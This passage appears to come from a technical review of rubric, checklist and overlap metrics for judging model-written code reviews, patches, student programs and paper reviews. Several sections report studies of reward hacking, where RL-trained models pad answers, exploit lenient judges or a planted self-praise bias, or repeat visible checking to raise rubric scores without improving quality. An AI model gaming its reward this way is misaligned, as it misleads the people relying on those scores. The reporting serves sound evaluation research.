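| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11.0 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
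| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 34.2 |

Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder have the same coverage, but Qwen's reviews have almost four times the ROUGE-L score. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 are nearly equal on ROUGE-L, but GPT-4.1 scores 8.6 points higher on coverage.

These pairs fit a wider pattern. Across the 25 models tested without special training, the published averages for ROUGE-L and coverage have a Spearman correlation of 0.63. Much of that correlation comes from a few weak models that score low on both. Among the 19 models with a ROUGE-L above 10, the correlation is only 0.26. Their ROUGE-L scores range from 11.7 to 13.7, while their coverage ranges from 22.5 to 34.2.

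Zhang and colleagues take the wider spread of coverage scores as a sign that coverage measures review quality better, but disagreement between the metrics does not show which one is right. GPT-4.1 may have found more faults than DeepSeek-R1, but it may also have made more comments, or left more clean changes without comment. Phi-4's low overlap could come from padding, which would be a real fault, or from harmless differences in format. To settle the question, developers would have to rate the reviews without seeing either score. The ratings collected for CRScore are a good reason to distrust overlap metrics in code review, but they don't validate the Sphinx checklist.

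### What the validation covered

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 20 reviewers from software engineering about the benchmark. For each case, the reviewers rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Some statements concerned the accuracy of GPT-4o's review and the completeness of the checklist, and others concerned whether the system would be useful in daily work. The average rating was 4.13. The number of cases is 30 in the main text but 20 in the appendix.

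This is evidence that the reviews and checklists look sensible to programmers, but it is limited. All 12 statements were favourable, so respondents who tend to agree with any statement would raise the average. The survey also included no deliberately poor checklists for comparison.

The reported intraclass correlation of 0.87 also needs care. It is the form called ICC(2,k), which measures the reliability of the average rating from all *k* raters. The reliability of a single rater, ICC(2,1), is lower. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of dental advice, gives the formulas for both, and combining them leads to

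$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\text{ICC}(2,k)}{k-(k-1)\,\text{ICC}(2,k)} = \frac{0.87}{20 - 19 \times 0.87} \approx 0.25$$

Zhang and colleagues do not report the 0.25, which is calculated from their published figure on the assumption that all 20 people rated every case. It means that only about a quarter of the variation in one person's ratings reflects differences that the raters would agree on. Most ratings were 4 or 5, and this narrow range may partly explain the low figure. The raters could have liked most of the checklists and still disagreed about which were better. By the same formula, the average of three raters would have a reliability of only 0.50.

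The larger gap is that nobody compared the judge's counts with human counts, whereas Zeng and colleagues did compare the verdicts of SWR-Bench's judge with human judgement. The survey covered the reviews and checklists but not the scores. Because the judge reports only a count, nobody can check its verdicts on individual checklist items afterwards.

Errors in the counts could be large compared with the differences between models. If the judge credited one in ten of the items that a review did not address, a model with a true coverage of 25% would score 32.5%. Such errors could also change the ranking if they raised the scores of long reviews more, which is plausible because the judge is instructed to accept a mere mention of an item.

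### Training on the score

Zhang and colleagues also used the checklists to train models, in two stages. In fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce GPT-4o's reviews of the training changes. In reinforcement learning, it writes 16 reviews of the same change, a judge scores each against the checklist, and training makes the higher-scoring reviews more likely. The judge in this stage was OpenAI's o3-mini. The reward is

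$$R = \gamma \cdot r$$

where *r* is the checklist score and γ is a length penalty. γ is 1 until the review exceeds a set multiple of the checklist's length. For much longer reviews it falls, at a rate that grows with the square of the excess, until it reaches a minimum.

| Model | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
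| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25.2 | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8 | 38.0 | not available |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 41.1 | not available |

Using coverage as a reward added 1.6 and 1.8 points for the two Qwen models. The much larger gains for the GPT models came from imitating the reviews.

The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 40% in coverage, which is the relative gain of the fine-tuned GPT-4o over the ordinary GPT-4o, or 11.7 points. The introduction names GPT-4.1 as the baseline, but the gain over GPT-4.1 is only 20%, or 6.9 points. Clean changes account for 10 available points, so the trained model's whole lead over GPT-4.1 could in principle come from making no comment more often.

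The trained models also had an advantage because the same pipeline wrote both their training reviews and the benchmark's checklists. They could learn which differences GPT-4o tends to comment on and how it phrases them. In the Feast example, the trained model's review repeatedly refers to "the reference version", although the published reviewing prompt contains no such version. The phrase makes sense in step 3 of the pipeline, where GPT-4o compares two versions, but it would puzzle a developer. The gain may reflect both better reviewing and better imitation of GPT-4o. Testing the trained models against problems that human reviewers raised, as in SWR-Bench, would help separate the two.

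### The length penalty

To find out what each part of the reward contributed, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model with different rewards.

| Reward | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, with length penalty | 11.52 | 13.15 | 25.73 |
| Checklist, without length penalty | 3.25 | 4.86 | 25.35 |
| General grade from a judge model | 11.07 | 12.24 | 25.12 |

Removing the penalty hardly changed coverage, but ROUGE-L fell by almost two thirds. When precision and recall have equal weight, ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the reviews were about as long as their references with the penalty, and the number of matching words stayed the same without it, the reviews would have had to grow to about 4.4 times the length of the references to cause this drop. If the extra text added matching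 words, they would have had to be even longer. The overlap metrics thus reflected a problem that coverage did not, excess length, which matters to anyone who has to read the reviews, though a word count would have shown it more directly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to game the reward with verbose text that superficially matches the checklist. The benchmark results only partly support this, because the longer reviews did not score higher. o3-mini may have given longer reviews higher rewards during training, or the reviews may have grown simply because the reward did not penalize length. Training with the checklist reward also beat training with a general grade by only 0.6 points on the checklist metric, and the paper gives no margin of error.

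On other tasks, extra length does raise the score. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write how-to instructions, with an additional reward for staying close to the length of a reference. In a preliminary run without that reward, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote outputs about 50% longer and scored 67.0 on the benchmark instead of 48.6.

### When the reward rises and quality does not

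*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) suggests that checklist rewards encourage models to attend to the whole instruction. But a model trained on a score for long enough may learn to raise it without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen with a checklist reward if the judge credits items wrongly or the checklist omits something that matters.

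In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) giving the reward. Three leading models checked the judge's verdicts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of items newly marked as met by the judge that all three checkers rejected.

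| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited items were apparently not met. The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size: the answer met only part of an item, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, or the answer was only loosely related to the item. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges. Sphinx's rule of splitting comments into the smallest possible steps should reduce the first kind of error but not the other two.

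A better judge did not solve the problem of omissions. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three checkers preferred its answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. They were also 2.8 times as long. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency to pad answers to satisfy items about completeness.

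Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. The Sphinx checklists are similarly one-sided, because only the clean changes reward a model for leaving a comment out. Sphinx's length penalty discourages padding, but a short false alarm still carries no penalty.

The decline in overall quality is less certain than the growth in length. The researchers trained each version only once, and no people rated the answers. When judging without a rubric, the checkers also had instructions to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have favoured the untrained model.

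In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that a judge's bias can cause such damage, because they planted the bias themselves. They trained a small model on HealthBench and added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer praised itself. The model's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1, whereas the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. They tried eight combinations of bias and data set, and six produced reward hacking.

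*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports a different form of the exploit in mathematics. A model rewarded with one rubric score per solution got stuck rechecking and rewriting its own steps in 48.1% of its attempts at a set of competition problems. Visible checking earned rubric points whether or not it improved the answer. The share fell to 26.5% when credit for each rubric item went only to the step it concerned and the rubric reward was kept separate from the reward for a correct answer.

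A less demanding remedy is to change which items count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the problem with an 8-billion-parameter model and medical rubrics. On difficult health questions, the score given by a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score given by the training judge kept rising to 72%. They then left a random 30% to 50% of the items out of the reward at each step, so that the model could not rely on any single item.

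This helped most on science questions, where leaving out half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. On the health questions, the score rose only from 28.2% to 30.1%. Even on science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when every item counted.

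## Program code: rubric scores against test results

Unlike a summary or a review comment, a program can be run to see what it does. Running it can show that overlap metrics have judged it badly. Suppose the reference is the Python function `def add(a, b): return a + b`, which has twelve tokens if each name, keyword, operator and punctuation mark counts as one. A candidate with a minus sign in place of the plus sign matches eleven of the twelve but returns the wrong answer. Another candidate, `add = lambda x, y: x + y`, returns the right answer but shares only four of its ten tokens with the reference.

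| Candidate | Single-token precision | BLEU-4, unsmoothed | Result of `add(2, 3)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def add(a, b): return a - b` | 0.92 | 0.83 | -1 (wrong) |
| `add = lambda x, y: x + y` | 0.40 | 0 | 5 (right) |

As a partial remedy, Evtikhiev and colleagues mention renaming the variables in both programs by order of appearance. This would raise the correct candidate's precision to 0.80, which is still below the broken candidate's.

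A checklist item such as "Returns the sum of its two arguments" would distinguish the two candidates if the judge read the code correctly. A test doesn't require a judge to read the code, but it needs an input that exposes the fault. For example, `add(2, 0)` returns 2 with either operator, so both candidates would pass that test.

### How large a BLEU difference has to be

In 2022, when many papers still compared code generators by BLEU, Evtikhiev and colleagues tested how large a difference in score had to be before programmers would agree that one model was better. They used two data sets. CoNaLa consists of Stack Overflow questions with Python answers, usually one line long, and five models answered its 472 test questions. The other has 66 test cards from the game Hearthstone, and two models wrote a Python class implementing each card's rules.

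Programmers rated the outputs from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem), with 3 meaning that the code needed a slight change. Each CoNaLa answer received about 4.5 ratings on average, and four people rated every Hearthstone class. The table shows the CoNaLa results, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100. ChrF is an overlap metric that counts shared runs of characters.

| Model | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF | Programmers' rating |
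|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 33.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| TranX, with extra training data | 31.5 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX, with extra data and reranking | 33.1 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

Codex and the best TranX model have almost the same BLEU score, but programmers rated Codex about 20 points higher. One reason is that BLEU can give useless code a moderate score. When the task was to join the strings `['a', 'b', 'c']`, the baseline answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join the strings and has the wrong last letter, yet its BLEU score was 48. An average of 50 could therefore come from a model that always writes such code, or from one that writes perfect code half the time and code that scores zero the other half.

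Including the artificial models described earlier, the team had 81 models to compare on CoNaLa. For pairs of models whose metric scores differed significantly, the table shows how often the programmers' ratings either showed no significant difference or favoured the model with the lower metric score.

| Difference in metric score, CoNaLa | BLEU | CodeBLEU | ChrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 points | 15.1% | 9.4% | 16.2% |
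| 5 to 10 points | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| More than 10 points | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Evtikhiev and colleagues recommend a difference of at least five points on CoNaLa, and two on Hearthstone, before claiming with 95% confidence that one model is better. Their own results show that these margins are too small for BLEU. On CoNaLa, BLEU's error rate fell below 5% only for differences above ten points. On Hearthstone, programmers did not confirm 24% of BLEU differences between two and four points, or 27% of larger ones. The Hearthstone result is less reliable because all 29 models were derived from two real ones that programmers rated about equally. Still, researchers at the time claimed progress based on much smaller differences.

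CodeBLEU, which dates from 2020, tries to take account of how programs work. It is a weighted average of four scores:

- ordinary n-gram overlap
- n-gram overlap with more weight on the language's keywords
- similarity of the syntax trees, which show how the parts of each program fit together
- similarity of the data flow, meaning which values each variable depends on

Changing the plus sign to a minus sign in the `add` function alters neither the shape of its syntax tree nor its data flow, so CodeBLEU's comparisons of these features would do little to expose the error. In the 2022 study, CodeBLEU found a significant difference between Codex and the TranX models, which BLEU did not, but it found none among the three TranX versions, although programmers told them apart. Including pairs for which a metric found no significant difference, CodeBLEU disagreed with programmers on 16.5% of CoNaLa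 pairs, compared with 18.0% for BLEU and 8.5% for ChrF. CoNaLa's one-line answers contain little structure to compare, but even on the longer Hearthstone classes, CodeBLEU had the highest disagreement of the six metrics.

Evtikhiev and colleagues did not expect tests to replace such metrics completely. Writing tests takes work for every new language and task, and two programs that both fail can differ in how much repair they need. They compare two answers to the task of removing empty (`None`) entries from a dictionary. The first filters the entries but has a stray bracket, and the second just lists all the values. Both fail any test, but a programmer could fix the first in seconds. Rubrics can also give partial credit to failing programs, without comparing them to a reference.

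### Rubrics written from the repository

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task describes a problem and supplies the project's code from before the fix. A model submits a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes only if all the designated tests pass, including old ones that the change should not break.

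Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, scored patches for these tasks without running them. A model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) explores the project's files and writes a rubric of yes-or-no items. These cover the location and extent of the edits, whether they do what the task asks, whether they avoid harm such as weakened tests, and how the changed program should behave. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. A judge model then reads each patch and decides whether it meets each item, and the score is the weighted share of items met.

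The team used the scores to choose the best of 16 patches that a weaker model had written for each task. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the real tests.

| Way of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Running tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge's overall estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
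| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics did better than tests written by the same model, probably because a generated test has to run properly before it can separate good patches from bad. When Claude wrote rubrics from the task description alone, without access to the project's files, the share of chosen patches that passed fell by 4.0 points for one model's patches and 1.4 points for the other's, and the rubric items became vaguer. For example, one item required a change to "the kbd role implementation file", while the version written with file access gave the names of the class and the file to change.

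*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to measure how much of a task's requirements a patch meets, whereas choosing among patches requires only that better ones score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the rubric from a copy of the project without its version history, so it cannot look up the real fix there. Its instructions require items that any correct solution could satisfy. Items about added tests or documentation can have a weight of at most 1.

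The developers' own patch affects only the length of the rubric. If that patch changes *L* lines, the target number of items is

$$N = \min\left(60,\ \text{round}\left(8 + \frac{L}{12}\right)\right)$$

A 24-line fix calls for 10 rubric items, which is also the median for the 500 rubrics. The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the task description, the patch and the item text, but not the item weights or the rest of the project's code. Each rubric costs about 25 cents, and judging a patch costs about half a cent.

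### How far the scores of passing and failing patches overlap

Gerek and colleagues scored 7,291 patches that 15 coding systems had submitted for the 500 tasks. The systems date from 2024 and 2025.

| Test result | Patches | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3,685 | 0.836 | 0.885 |
| Failed | 3,606 | 0.513 | 0.500 |

The averages are far apart, but the scores overlap. Of the failing patches, 645 (17.9%) scored at least as high as the average passing patch. Of the passing patches, 289 (7.8%) scored no higher than the average failing one. If a developer accepted every patch with a score of 0.836 or more, between 16% and 26% of the accepted patches would be ones that failed the tests. (The range follows from the published counts and medians.)

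Some tasks are harder than others, so a fairer comparison uses patches for the same task. On 400 tasks, at least one system passed and at least one failed. For each of these, the researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. The average was 0.826, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Every passing patch outscored every failing one on 27% of the tasks, and the scores did no better than chance on 9%.

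The team had automatically tuned the rubric-writing instructions against test results on 85 of the 500 tasks, which could have inflated this figure. This apparently did not happen, because the average was 0.838 on the other 415 tasks. Claude might also have memorized the developers' published fixes during training and given higher scores to patches that look like them. Passing patches that resembled the developers' fix did score higher, but even passing patches with less than half of the fix's token patterns outscored failing ones with a probability of 0.763.

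Overlap with the developers' code is a poor standard for judging patches. In the same check, 62% of the passing patches contained fewer than half of the developers' added lines word for word.

A patch's score depends on the rubric used to grade it. When the judge graded the same patches five times with the same rubric, the scores had an average correlation of 0.985 between runs. But when Claude wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average. The developers' fixes, which all pass the tests, averaged only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. A fixed pass mark would therefore reject some patches that developers had already accepted.

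The score also separated passing patches from failing ones least well for the strongest system, which used Claude Opus 4.5 and passed 79.2% of its tasks. Its passing patches scored only 0.062 higher on average than its failing ones, compared with 0.480 for the weakest system. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a patch from a strong system will pass.

Gerek and colleagues think this pattern is a useful signal. Ranking the 15 systems by the average score of their failing patches gives almost the same order as ranking them by how many tasks they pass (Spearman correlation 0.968). Better systems may fail by smaller margins. The test records partly support this, since 29.8% of the strongest system's failures passed at least some of the tests for the new behaviour, compared with 3.8% of the weakest system's.

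However, the correlation was equally high among patches that passed none of those tests, and it is impossible to tell from the records which of these patches came closer. The judge may partly be rewarding the cleaner style of stronger systems. Programmers would have to rank the failing patches to settle this, but nobody rated any patches for the study.

### Failing patches with high scores

A test can be stricter than the task description. In one task, a date form in the web framework Django crashed if the year was too large. Thirteen of the 15 systems extended the existing error handling, so that the form returned the numbers the user had typed, as it already did for other invalid dates. The developers' fix returned the text "0-0-0". The tests accept only that text, which is not in the task description, so all 15 systems failed, although nine of their patches had a perfect rubric score.

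Such tests may be common among difficult tasks. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only hard tasks.

In other cases the patch really is broken. For a task from the astronomy library Astropy, one patch made the requested changes but also left a stray line of code in another function, so Python could not load the file. The patch still scored 0.943. The stray line was visible in the patch, but the rubric had no item on whether the code was valid Python. A syntax checker would find this error without any tests, and Gerek and colleagues point out that the same checker could be used for every project in the same language.

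A patch that meets most requirements but misses one that matters can also score fairly high and still fail the tests, because the rubric score includes partial credit, which the benchmark doesn't give. Failing patches that passed some of the tests for the new behaviour averaged 0.719, compared with 0.474 for those that passed none.

### Passing patches with low scores

A low rubric score may point to a fault that the tests miss. In another Django task, the default sort order of some data wrongly affected how database queries grouped their results. One patch stopped all sort orders from affecting the grouping, including those a programmer requests explicitly, which should still affect it. The tests use only the default order, so the patch passed. The rubric had an item about explicit orders, and the judge correctly marked it as unmet.

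That patch scored only 0.083, however, and its real fault explains only part of the low score. Two other failed items required the developers' particular method. The judge also failed the patch on three items where, according to Gerek and colleagues, its behaviour was arguably correct. Dropping those two items and reversing those three verdicts would raise the score to 0.50.

Judges can also give different scores to equivalent patches. One task required changing a single default setting for file permissions, and four systems submitted effectively the same change and nothing else. Three of the patches scored 0.76 and the fourth scored 0.24.

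*Agentic Rubrics* estimates how often low rubric scores for passing patches are justified. On 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues examined the rubric items failed by patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. They classed 54% of these failures as useful, most often because the patch missed the cause of the problem or an unusual case. The other 46% were over-specified, redundant or mismatched with the task.

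GPT-5, not people, did this classification, using the task description, the tests and the developers' patch. It had also given the original verdicts, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. If its labels are right, nearly half of the failed items are not good reasons to reject a patch.

In one of the paper's examples, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure with a small inset chart. A patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. It passed the tests, but it misplaced the inset in the saved figure. One rubric item usefully covered preserving the inset's position and size. Another required setting a particular attribute before a particular call, although a programmer could fix the crash in other ways.

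### Marking student programs

A student can understand a problem and still submit a program that doesn't run, which gives teachers another reason to look beyond tests. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) includes an exam answer that uses invalid Java to create a list. The program cannot compile, so it would fail every test. Under the rubric, the answer loses one mark for that step and receives the other eight.

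The study covers 230 student submissions. Eighty come from a university exam in object-oriented programming, where students completed seven methods worth 35 marks in total. The other 150 are solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. Two human graders agreed on the marks for each submission, using a rubric written for that question. For the algorithm problems, the rubric lists the steps of several valid solutions. To check whether two words are anagrams, for example, a student can count the letters or sort both words and compare them. The grading model identifies the student's approach and applies the matching steps, so programs that take different approaches can earn full marks.

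Pathak and colleagues introduced a measure called leniency to show whether a model marks too generously:

$$\text{leniency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat E_i - \hat B_i\right)$$

Here $\hat E_i$ is the model's mark for submission *i* and $\hat B_i$ is the human mark, both as fractions of the maximum. A value of 0 means that the model's marks equal the human marks on average, and negative values mean that the model is stricter. These are the results for the exam:

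| Grading method | Spearman correlation with human marks | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore, a similarity score from a neural network | 0.482 | not applicable |
| GPT-4o mini, one rubric item per call | 0.795 | -0.329 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole rubric in one call | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole rubric in one call | 0.841 | -0.008 |

GPT-4o mini deducted an average of 11.5 more marks out of 35 than the human graders when it judged one item at a time, despite instructions to mark liberally. Rao and Callison-Burch found much smaller differences between the two procedures with newer models, so this may be a weakness of an older, smaller judge. The prompts also differed in other ways.

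Leniency alone does not show whether marking is accurate, because generous and harsh errors cancel out. Claude's leniency was almost zero, but its marks ranked the students less accurately than GPT-4o mini's did.

The paper's title overstates the value of question-specific rubrics. On the algorithm problems, marks from a panel of models had a correlation of 0.763 with the human marks when the panel used question-specific rubrics and 0.510 when it used a generic one. On the exam, the two kinds of rubric did equally well (0.902 and 0.909), perhaps because the panel also had a model solution and most students followed a similar plan. The human graders had also used the question-specific rubrics, which favours those rubrics in the comparison. The study shows that a model can apply a teacher's marking scheme, but leaves open whether the scheme measures what students understand.

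### Using tests and rubrics together

Some programming work is hard to test. Refactoring, for example, improves the structure of code without changing what it does, so the old tests should pass before and after. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 70 refactoring tasks, 90 test-writing tasks, and 124 questions about how a body of code works. Experienced engineers wrote the rubrics. Three experts then reviewed each task, and the team removed any item that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

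A refactoring patch must pass the tests and meet every required rubric item. If only the tests counted, each of the eight models compared would have passed 60% to 80% of the time. The share of patches that met all the required items was about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Part of this gap comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, in which a patch fails if it misses one required item. Models often left the old code in place beside the new version or failed to remove all the duplication.

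A task from the load-testing tool k6 required adding a function that reused earlier results and removing an old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new function but kept the old one. The new one repeated the work on every call, which a test exposed. Unused code usually doesn't change results, so a rubric is better suited to finding it.

Running code can also reveal when tests are too weak. For tasks that ask for new tests, the benchmark runs a model's tests on the working program, then replaces the function under test with an empty stand-in and runs them again. Good tests should fail the second time. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a test that expected 0, and the stand-in always returned 0, so the test passed on the broken program. The rubric covers what this check leaves out, such as whether the tests include the required unusual cases.

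In *SWE Atlas*, model judges' verdicts agree well with human ones. On 200 verdicts, three judges had kappas of 0.78 to 0.88 with people, and the team chose the highest-scoring one, Claude Opus 4.5, as the judge for the benchmark. On a separate set of 1,306 verdicts, three judge models had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 with one another. The two checks used different versions of the models, so they do not show whether judges agree more with people than with each other. The paper gives no figure for agreement between two people. Even rare errors matter, because an answer fails if the judge wrongly fails a single item.

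Where tests exist, they are better evidence than rubric scores of whether a program runs and gives the right results for the inputs they cover. The Astropy file does not load, and a judge's favourable reading of the patch cannot outweigh that. Tests do not show how the program handles other inputs, whether the change is in a sensible place, whether it includes unnecessary edits, or whether it meets untested requirements. Rubrics can address these questions, but the developer still has to check the items marked as failed, since many of those verdicts may be wrong. If a patch meets every rubric item but fails a test, the test is worth checking, since it may not match the task, as happened with the Django date form.

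Rubrics and tests can also compensate for each other's errors. In *Agentic Rubrics*, Raghavendra and colleagues combined rubric scores with the results of model-written tests and chose passing patches more often than with either method alone.

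## Paper reviews and answers in list form

A review of a scientific paper divides into separate strengths and weaknesses, and the answer to "Which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022?" divides into titles. A grader can measure the coverage of the film answer by counting how many of the winning titles it includes, because a complete list of winners exists. Coverage is harder to measure for a review, because nobody has a complete list of a paper's faults.

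### Splitting reviews into comments

Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared human reviews of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, with reviews by five language models. Their coverage analysis uses 804 human reviews from 2025. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, copies each strength or weakness out of a review as a separate comment. For human reviews, Qwen is told to keep a criticism together with its reasons and to split a sentence that praises one thing and faults another. The instructions for model-written reviews omit the rule about reasons, so Qwen may split those reviews more finely and inflate their comment counts.

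Another model, Gemma 3 12B, then decides which human and generated comments match. It answers yes if one comment contains "at least one substantive piece of information" from the other. Recall is the share of human comments with at least one match, and precision is the share of generated comments with at least one match. Two further measures count all the matches. With *m* human comments, *n* generated ones, and $M_{ij} = 1$ if human comment *i* matches generated comment *j*, they are

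$$\text{generated per human} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{human per generated} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}$$

Suppose a human reviewer lists five weaknesses of a paper about a spam filter, and a model lists eight, labelled A to H. The human reviewer did not mention F, G and H, which concern training costs, privacy and error bars.

| Human comment | Matching generated comments |
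|---|---|
| Tests the filter on only one data set | A: "Please add a second data set"; B: "The results may not hold for other emails"; D: "The experiments are not thorough" |
| Leaves out the best existing filter | C: "The comparisons use outdated filters"; D |
| Does not test which parts of the method matter | D |
| Only combines two known methods | none |
| Uses undefined symbols | E: "Equation 4 has a symbol with no definition" |

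The model covers four of the five human comments, so recall is 0.80. Five of its eight comments match a human comment, so precision is 0.63. The seven matches average 1.4 matching generated comments per human comment and 0.88 matching human comments per generated comment. Comment D, a vague complaint, accounts for three of the seven matches. Without it, recall would be 0.60.

Vague praise has the same effect. For one paper in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a single broad strength written by a Llama model matched six separate human strengths. That study therefore measures coverage on weaknesses alone. The PRAIB results fit this, with an average recall of 0.89 for strengths and 0.79 for weaknesses, although the models also wrote more strengths than people did, which makes them easier to cover. These are the results for weaknesses:

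| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Recall | Precision | Generated per human comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.58 | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.06 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1.73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.93 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 2.35 |

GPT-5 has the best recall and precision, but it lists nearly twice as many weaknesses as a human reviewer. Its comments are also longer, at about 255 characters compared with 172 for human comments, and a longer comment is more likely to share some information with another.

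The matching is probably too lenient. On average, each weakness listed by a human reviewer matched 1.70 of DeepSeek's, or about two in five of those it wrote. That is a lot for comments that are supposed to make separate points. Żurawicki and colleagues do not report any human check of the matches.

Their published figures for human comments per generated comment also don't fit the stated definition. Every comment that counts towards precision matches at least one human comment, so this average can't be lower than the precision, yet GPT-5's is 0.56. The figures are closer to the number of human comments covered divided by the number of generated comments, which would be 4/8, or 0.50, in the spam filter example.

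### Turning reviews into a checklist

Another approach is to turn a paper's reviews into a checklist before grading. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) did this to test a system that evaluates research ideas by searching the published literature. For each of 130 papers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 reconstructed the research idea without the results. It then copied out the reviewers' sentences about the idea, merged repeated points and rewrote them as self-contained items, each labelled as a strength or weakness and as major or minor. For example, one item for a neuroscience study of attention is that the experiment lacks a neutral baseline condition.

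After six experts checked and corrected the drafts, 117 ideas with 1,076 items remained, about nine items per idea. The experts edited 79.1% of the review rubrics but only 13.4% of the research ideas. The paper uses "rubric" for a single item, but the experts worked through one list per idea, so 79.1% may be the share of lists with at least one change. Common faults were wrong severity labels and items about results or figures, which nobody could know from the idea alone. Evidently, a model can summarise a paper's plan much more reliably than it can turn reviews into a usable checklist.

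A judge based on GPT-4 then graded how well an evaluation covered each item:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does not mention the point |
| 2 | Mentions related ideas but misses the core meaning |
| 3 | Expresses part of the point |
| 4 | Expresses most of it, with minor omissions |
| 5 | Expresses it clearly |

The coverage score is the average grade over all items. The best version of ScholarEval scored 2.77, and OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, scored 2.28. Moussa and colleagues describe this as a relative improvement of more than 20%, but percentages on this scale are misleading because an evaluation that misses every point still scores 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores are 0.44 and 0.32, a relative improvement of 38%. The absolute scores are more informative because they show that even the better system left out much of what reviewers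 had raised.

An average grade near 3 could come from covering every point partially or half of them clearly, and a middling average BLEU score is ambiguous in the same way. A yes-or-no checklist avoids this ambiguity but has to count each partial match as a yes or a no.

Experts' opinions of the two systems agreed with the coverage scores. In a blind study, 18 researchers submitted their own ideas and rated 46 evaluations. ScholarEval averaged 7.8 for usefulness, compared with 6.6 for Deep Research. This supports the metric, but only for one pair of systems.

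### How much human reviewers overlap

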